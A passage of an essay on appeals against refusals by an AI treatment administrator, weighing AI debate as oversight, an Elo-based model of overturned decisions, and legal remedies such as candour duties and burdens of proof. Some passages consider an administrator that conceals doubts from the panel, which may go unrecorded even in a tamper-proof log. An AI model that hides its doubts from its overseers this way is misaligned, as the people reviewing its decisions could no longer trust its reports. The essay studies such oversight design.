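Cooperation may work better than a contest for some disputes. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two systems work together to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. This method improved the judge's accuracy by 12.9% on average. Courts could ask the administrator and the advocate for a joint list of the points they disagree on, but two similar systems might agree too easily and leave the decisive point off the list.

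None of these debaters was superhuman, and debate may work less well as the gap between judge and debater grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models how the success of oversight depends on the difference in ability between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. According to the summary of that paper in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate did best of four games at a given gap, but success in all four fell as the stronger system improved. An advocate closes the gap between the resident and the administrator but not the gap between the panel and the administrator.

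### How many decisions would change

Experimenters usually give judges two answers that are equally likely to be right, but most of the refusals that reach a panel may be correct.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Chess players have ratings that predict how often one will beat another, and Khan and colleagues rated their debaters with the same formula. The challenger's chance of winning is

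1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where *d* is her side's overall lead in points. With no lead she wins half the time, and with a lead of 400 points she wins about 91% of the time. Let *d* be her side's lead in skill, plus a "truth advantage" if the refusal was wrong, or minus the same amount if it was correct.

Suppose people challenge 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are wrong. Without appeals, there would be 50 wrong results. The table shows what happens with appeals if the truth advantage is 100 or 400 points and the challenger's side is either as skilled as the administrator or 400 points less skilled.

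| Truth advantage | Challenger's skill | Wrong refusals overturned (of 50) | Correct refusals overturned (of 950) | Wrong results after appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 points behind | 8 | 51 | 93 |
| 100 | Equal | 32 | 342 | 360 |
| 400 | 400 points behind | 25 | 9 | 34 |
| 400 | Equal | 45 | 86 | 91 |

Equal advocates greatly help people whose refusals were wrong. With the smaller truth advantage, their chance of winning rises from 15% to 64%. But people whose refusals were correct also get equal advocates, and there are 19 times as many of them. Their chance of winning rises from 5% to 36%, so the panel overturns hundreds of correct refusals.

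If the two sides are equally skilled, how often the panel is right depends only on the truth advantage, which is how much easier the truth is to argue. The panel is right 64% of the time with an advantage of 100 points and 91% of the time with 400. With no advantage, it would be right only half the time, even though the sides were evenly matched.

Human judges in the experiments were right about stories 88% of the time, which by the same formula corresponds roughly to a truth advantage of 350 points. The 57.6% in the experiment by Carro and colleagues corresponds to about 50 points, and the 65.3% from weighted voting to about 110. The resident's appeal could fall anywhere in this range or outside it. The truth advantage might be very large in a dispute about a swapped blood test, because the panel can look at the label, and almost zero in a dispute about how to combine thirty measurements.

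In the model, equal advocates do better if more of the challenged refusals are wrong. If 300 of 1,000 challenged refusals are wrong and the truth advantage is 400 points, 157 results would be wrong with less skilled challengers, compared with 91 with equal advocates.

### What a burden of proof would change

In the model, the panel overturns a refusal whenever the challenger's side comes out ahead. A burden of proof would require the challenger's side to come out ahead by a clear margin. If that margin were 400 points, equally skilled challengers would get the results the table shows for challengers who are 400 points behind. Most correct refusals would then stand, but people with good cases would lose everything they had gained from having the advocate.

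It can still make sense to provide an advocate and then impose such a burden, because the tribunal can choose the burden openly, apply it to everyone and lower it when the evidence justifies doing so. The tribunal doesn't choose the size of a gap in skill, and nobody may know how large it is.

An advocate could also increase the truth advantage. A resident arguing alone might know that something is wrong but be unable to show it, while a capable advocate could point to the document that proves it. The story tournament results suggest that skill can have this effect. Suppose a challenger who was 400 points behind gets an equal advocate, the truth advantage rises from 100 to 400 points as a result, and the panel imposes a burden of 400 points. Solely because the truth is easier to recognise, the panel would overturn 25 wrong refusals instead of 8, and 9 correct ones instead of 51.

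No burden can make up for a truth advantage that is too small. With an advantage of 100 points, a challenger with a good case is at most about 3.2 times as likely to win as one with a bad case, however heavy the burden. If there are 19 correct refusals for every wrong one, appeals reduce the total number of mistakes only if a good case is more than 19 times as likely to win as a bad one. That requires an advantage of more than about 256 points, which means the panel must be right at least 81% of the time when equally skilled sides argue without a burden. Human judges reached that level in the debates about stories but not in the newer experiment. If 30% of the challenged refusals were wrong, the panel would need to be right only about 60% of the time.

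A tribunal could estimate these numbers from decisions with planted faults, though such tests have limits. It would also have to decide whether failing to correct a wrong refusal is as bad as overturning a correct one, which may deprive another patient of a place.

The burden of proof could vary by issue. The panel could readily overturn a refusal when the advocate identified a mistake that its members could check, and require much stronger proof when the two systems disagreed about reasoning that no member could follow. Most correct refusals would then stand, but a resident refused because of a mistake too subtle for the panel to check would probably lose, even if the advocate had found it.

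## Other ways to reduce the challenger's disadvantage

*Steel and Morris* leaves states free to choose how to make the resident's appeal fairer, so an equally capable advocate is only one option. A state could restrict how the administrator argues, make it reveal the weak points in its own case, or change who has to prove what. It could also give more of the work to the panel or to an organisation that represents many patients. Most of these remedies would work without a superhuman machine on the resident's side, and a state could try them now on the simpler algorithms that public bodies already use.

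### Limits on how the administrator argues

English courts already limit written argument in judicial review, where a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025*, a party's written outline of its argument must not exceed 25 pages without permission. Court staff can return an outline that is too long.

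These limits exist mainly to save judges' time, but in the resident's appeal they could also make the administrator less persuasive, as limits on length and speed did for the AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Limiting claims may work better than limiting pages, because the number of checkable claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words, and a capable system could fit many claims into 25 pages. A tribunal could allow each side, say, thirty factual claims, each with a reference to the record.

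The tribunal would have to do the counting, because models in the experiment followed length instructions only loosely. The researchers had to adjust each model's target every day to get the right average.

Stopping the administrator from tailoring its arguments to individual panel members would be much harder, because a tailored argument can look like any other. The tribunal could choose the panel by lot after both sides had filed their arguments, so neither side would know in advance who would read them. This would not help at an oral hearing, where the administrator could see who it was addressing.

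Tailoring arguments to the listener may not be the main problem with present systems. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested giving a model information about the person it was talking to, but identifies the amount of checkable information the model provides as a key source of persuasive power. That amount explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions tested. A superintelligence might gain far more from knowing its audience than present systems do.

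Limits can also hide good reasons. If the refusal depends on how thirty measurements interact, an administrator limited to plain language might say only that the resident's heart and kidney results together make the treatment less likely to work. That could be true but too vague to test. People who talked to the restricted AI systems rated their learning about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale than people who talked to the unrestricted ones. Some of that difference may not reflect a real loss of learning, since inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones. A sensible compromise would be to let the administrator file its full reasoning in an annex for experts to examine, and show the panel only the short version.

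The resident would only have to trust whoever enforced the limits, but the limits would not help her find the mistake.

### A duty to reveal the case against the refusal

Public authorities in English judicial review owe the court a duty of candour. They must disclose relevant information that harms their own case, because they should aim to help the court rather than to win at all costs (Public Law Project, 2019).

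O'Loughlin, in *Government’s Duty of Candour*, traces the duty to a 1986 case about a council that had refused someone a university grant. The council argued it did not have to make the applicant's case. The applicant lost, but the court said judicial review should proceed "with all the cards face upwards on the table", and that the authority starts with most of the cards.

According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, the duty can require an authority to go beyond handing over facts by identifying the material that hurts its case and explaining why it matters. The authority must write clearly, without "spin", and keep asking itself whether its defence is still viable. A stricter version applies when someone challenges a search warrant and the court considers secret material in their absence. The authority's barrister must then point out anything in that material that might support the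 challenger.

A state could impose the stricter version on the administrator in every appeal. In the resident's case, the administrator would have to tell the panel that its estimate depended heavily on the April blood test, that a new test might change the result, and that some similar patients had done well. The resident would then know that her tablets mattered. This would take very little extra work, because the administrator would already have most of the information.

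The duty of candour is, in the guide's words, "self policing", so it depends on the party it is supposed to restrain. It can fail even when nobody is dishonest. In *R (HM & Ors.) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2022), the Administrative Court examined how the Home Office had defended its seizure of phones from migrants who crossed from France in small boats. Until November 2020, officials had an unlawful policy of taking every migrant's phone if they could. The Home Secretary at first denied that this policy existed.

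The Home Secretary's lawyers wrongly believed that the policy had ended in June 2020, when officials had changed only how much data they copied from the phones. The government's barrister asked for more information and held a telephone conference. He thought a Home Office legal adviser was listening and could correct mistakes, but she had never opened the invitation. The Home Secretary did not admit the policy until June 2021. The court made no finding of bad faith and blamed the failure on pressure, unclear policies and poor enquiries.

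An AI administrator would probably avoid that kind of confusion, since the same system would make the decision and defend it. But it could disclose only the weaknesses it had noticed, and a benevolent administrator that noticed a fatal one would already have changed the decision. Candour would therefore be most useful for lesser doubts, and for facts whose importance only the resident could recognise.

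If the administrator were not honest, the panel might have little else to rely on. The Administrative Court explained that candour allows judges to decide these cases without establishing the facts themselves. One precaution would be to make the administrator record its doubts, when it takes each decision, in a log it cannot alter. A reviewer could then compare the log with what the administrator told the panel, although a system that planned to hide a doubt might never record it.

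Parliament may soon add criminal penalties for some failures of candour. AP (2026) reports that in July 2026 the House of Commons unanimously approved a bill known as the Hillsborough Law, after a 1989 stadium disaster in which 97 football fans died and the police covered up their own mistakes. Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*, written while the bill was before the House of Lords, explains that it would make authorities and officials criminally liable if they fail to be candid in inquiries and investigations. The duty of candour could also cover a private company that had supplied a public authority with defective software.

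The bill is aimed at inquiries rather than ordinary appeals, so it would probably not help the resident directly. The threat of prosecution might lead a company to train its model to be candid, but it might also discourage the company from finding out what its model conceals.

### A burden of proof on the administrator

If the panel cannot decide who is right, the refusal normally stands. A state could reverse this rule, so that the resident wins unless the administrator proves that the refusal was correct. The resident would then have to trust only the panel, and the rule itself would cost almost nothing to introduce.

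However, the rule would help her only when the panel was in doubt, and a very persuasive administrator might leave the panel with no doubts. A burden of proof may therefore help her least against the most persuasive opponents, when she needs it most.

Placing the burden of proof on the administrator would also overturn sound decisions. In the rating model, a burden that exactly cancelled the administrator's lead in skill would overturn as many correct refusals as an equal advocate would, but it would not add the new evidence that an advocate might find.

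Resolving doubt in the challenger's favour is easier to justify in a criminal trial, where acquitting one person does not convict another. If the resident gets a place because the panel is unsure, another patient loses one, and the panel might be just as unsure about that patient. The region could fund an extra place whenever someone wins only because the panel is unsure, but it would then pay for some treatments that were unlikely to work.

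A narrower burden is more attractive. The administrator could be required to prove only what it is best placed to prove, such as that the blood sample was hers and that it applied the published threshold. If it failed to prove these things, the panel could order a fresh decision instead of ordering the treatment.

Some people would go further and have the administrator lose whenever it cannot justify its estimate in a way the panel can check. This would protect the resident against reasoning that nobody understands, but it could also mean that fewer patients benefit. Suppose 60% of the patients chosen by the administrator's full method benefit, compared with 55% under the best method that a panel could check. In a region with 1,000 places a year, using the checkable method would mean that 50 fewer people benefit annually.

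### A panel that investigates for itself

An inquisitorial tribunal gathers evidence and asks its own questions instead of only choosing between the parties' cases. The panel could order a new blood test, ask whether anything unusual happened in April and request the results of similar patients, even if the resident had not thought of any of this. An active mediator may explain why lawyers made no measurable difference in one of the Massachusetts housing trials.

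This would work well for mistakes that an experienced panel knows to look for, but less well for a flaw in the estimate, because the panel would have to put most of its questions to the administrator and could not assess the answers. The panel might need its own AI investigator, independent of the administrator and nearly as capable. The resident would then still have to trust a superhuman machine that was not working for her.

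Unlike an advocate, a neutral investigator would not have to argue against refusals it thought were correct, so the panel would hear fewer clever arguments for wrong conclusions. But if the investigator wrongly decided that a refusal was sound, nobody at the hearing would be responsible for arguing against it. The panel might also be reluctant to doubt the findings of an inquiry it had ordered itself.

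Investigations take time too. If each panel spent three hours on an appeal instead of one, a country with a million appeals a year would need 1,875 panels rather than 625.

### Representing many patients together

An organisation that acts for thousands of patients could spot a pattern of refusals that the resident can't see from a single case. The organisation might be an ombudsman who investigates complaints, a patients' union that answers to its members, or a public defender's office that represents people at the state's expense. Kulveit argues that individuals need protective institutions as well as personal AI representatives, which lends some support to this approach.

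Such an organisation could sometimes detect a flaw in the administrator's method without understanding it. Suppose the administrator refused 100 patients because it gave each of them a 20% chance of benefiting, and they all later got the same treatment elsewhere. If the estimates were right, about 20 of them should benefit. If 35 did, luck would be a poor explanation, because 35 or more would benefit by chance less than once in a thousand times.

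One patient's recovery after a refusal would prove almost nothing, because the administrator expected one in five to recover. Even the result for 100 patients would need to be interpreted carefully, because those who found treatment elsewhere might have been healthier than the rest. But an ordinary statistician could investigate this, and the panel could follow the argument.

Collective representation has drawbacks for the individual. An office with limited staff would choose the cases that affected the most people, and the resident's swapped blood sample might not be among them. Its clients would also be competing for the same places. She would have to trust the office's priorities as well as its competence. Collective representation should therefore add to her right to bring her own appeal, not replace it.

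The office would also need secure funding and access to records from many patients. If the hospital could cut the office's budget or decide which outcomes it saw, the office would have much the same problem as an advocate that the hospital controlled.

### Contesting the decision step by step

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes turning a challenge into a formal dialogue. The decision-maker's side speaks first and has to support the decision. The two sides then take turns, and each has to answer the other's argument with a strong enough counterargument. The appeal succeeds if the decision-maker's side runs out of answers and fails if the challenger does.

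Either side can begin with a bare assertion, which the other can dispute by asserting the opposite. This works like asking "why?", because the first side must then give a reason. The other side can dispute the facts that reason depends on. Eventually the dialogue reaches facts in the record, such as a date of birth on an identity card. These normally count as the strongest arguments, though a party can still show that the record is wrong.

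In the resident's appeal, the administrator would first assert that her chance of benefiting was below the threshold. She would deny it, and the administrator might reply that patients with blood test results like hers from April rarely benefit. She could then say that she had been off her tablets at the time and produce the pharmacy records. The administrator would lose unless it could justify the refusal without that test.

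A format that lets the challenger keep asking why would help her more than a free exchange of long submissions, because asking why takes no special skill. It works partly like a burden of proof, since the administrator must justify its position whenever she disputes it. But a superhuman administrator would rarely run out of answers. If one reason depended on ten premises, she would have to decide which to dispute, and she might dispute nine true ones before reaching the false one.

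The rules could also exclude good arguments. Dignum and colleagues' examples include factual errors, claims about fairness and comparisons with similar people, but they say that automated arbitration would require a strict list of permitted arguments. If the list covered only factual errors, the resident could not object that the threshold itself was unjust. She would also have to trust whoever decided which arguments outranked others. Dignum and colleagues suggest that people could challenge the list too, and acknowledge that their approach still needs empirical testing.

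### Which remedies work together

These remedies differ most in which kinds of mistakes they are likely to correct. The table compares them for three possible mistakes in the resident's case.

| Remedy | The April test was misleading because she was off her tablets | The laboratory swapped her sample, and nobody has noticed | The method underestimates patients like her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on argument | Her point is easier to notice | No help in finding the mistake | No help in finding the mistake |
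| Candour | Shows her why the tablets matter | Helps if the administrator suspects a swap | Helps if the administrator doubts its method |
| Burden of proof on the administrator | Helps once she mentions the tablets | Helps if the administrator must prove whose sample it was | Helps if the panel is in doubt |
| Investigating panel | Likely to help | A new test could reveal the swap | Little help without its own AI system |
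| Collective representation | Helps if the office takes her case | Helps if the laboratory makes many such mistakes | Could reveal the flaw from patients' results |
| Structured contestation | Gives her a clear way to object | Little help unless someone suspects a swap | Little help unless she can identify the flaw |
| Equally capable AI advocate | Likely to help if she confides in it | Could spot an odd result and request a test | Could find the flaw unless it has the same blind spot |

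An AI advocate has the widest reach, but only if it is loyal and does not share the administrator's blind spots. Most of the alternatives require the resident to trust people and institutions whose work she or others can more easily check, which is a good reason to use several of them even if she has an advocate.

Candour and an advocate would strengthen each other. The advocate could use the administrator's disclosures to decide where to look, and could notice when something was missing. However, a state should be careful about copying the English duty in full, because claimants owe it too and must disclose material facts that count against them. If the resident had stopped taking her tablets again last week, her advocate might have to tell the panel, so she would have a reason not to tell her advocate. Since the administrator holds most of the information, it would be fairer to place the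 full duty on the administrator and require only that the resident not mislead the panel.

Limits on argument also fit well with an advocate, if they apply to both sides. Without them, the panel might have to read twice as many superhuman arguments. A step-by-step format could then focus the panel on the points where the two systems disagreed, and the panel could use its own powers to order any test that would settle one of them. An independent office could run the advocates, share what they found and watch for patterns in patients' results.

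An equal advocate and a heavy burden on the administrator work badly together because both correct for the same gap in skill. In the rating model, using both would overturn 475 of the 950 correct refusals, even where the truth was easy to recognise. If the resident has an equal advocate, the administrator's burden should cover only basic matters, such as the accuracy of the record.

A state that could not find a trustworthy advocate could still combine candour, an investigating panel and a well-funded public office. Together they would probably catch many factual mistakes and some flaws that affected large groups of patients. The resident would still be exposed to a subtle mistake in her own estimate if the administrator could not see it and it left no pattern in other patients' results.
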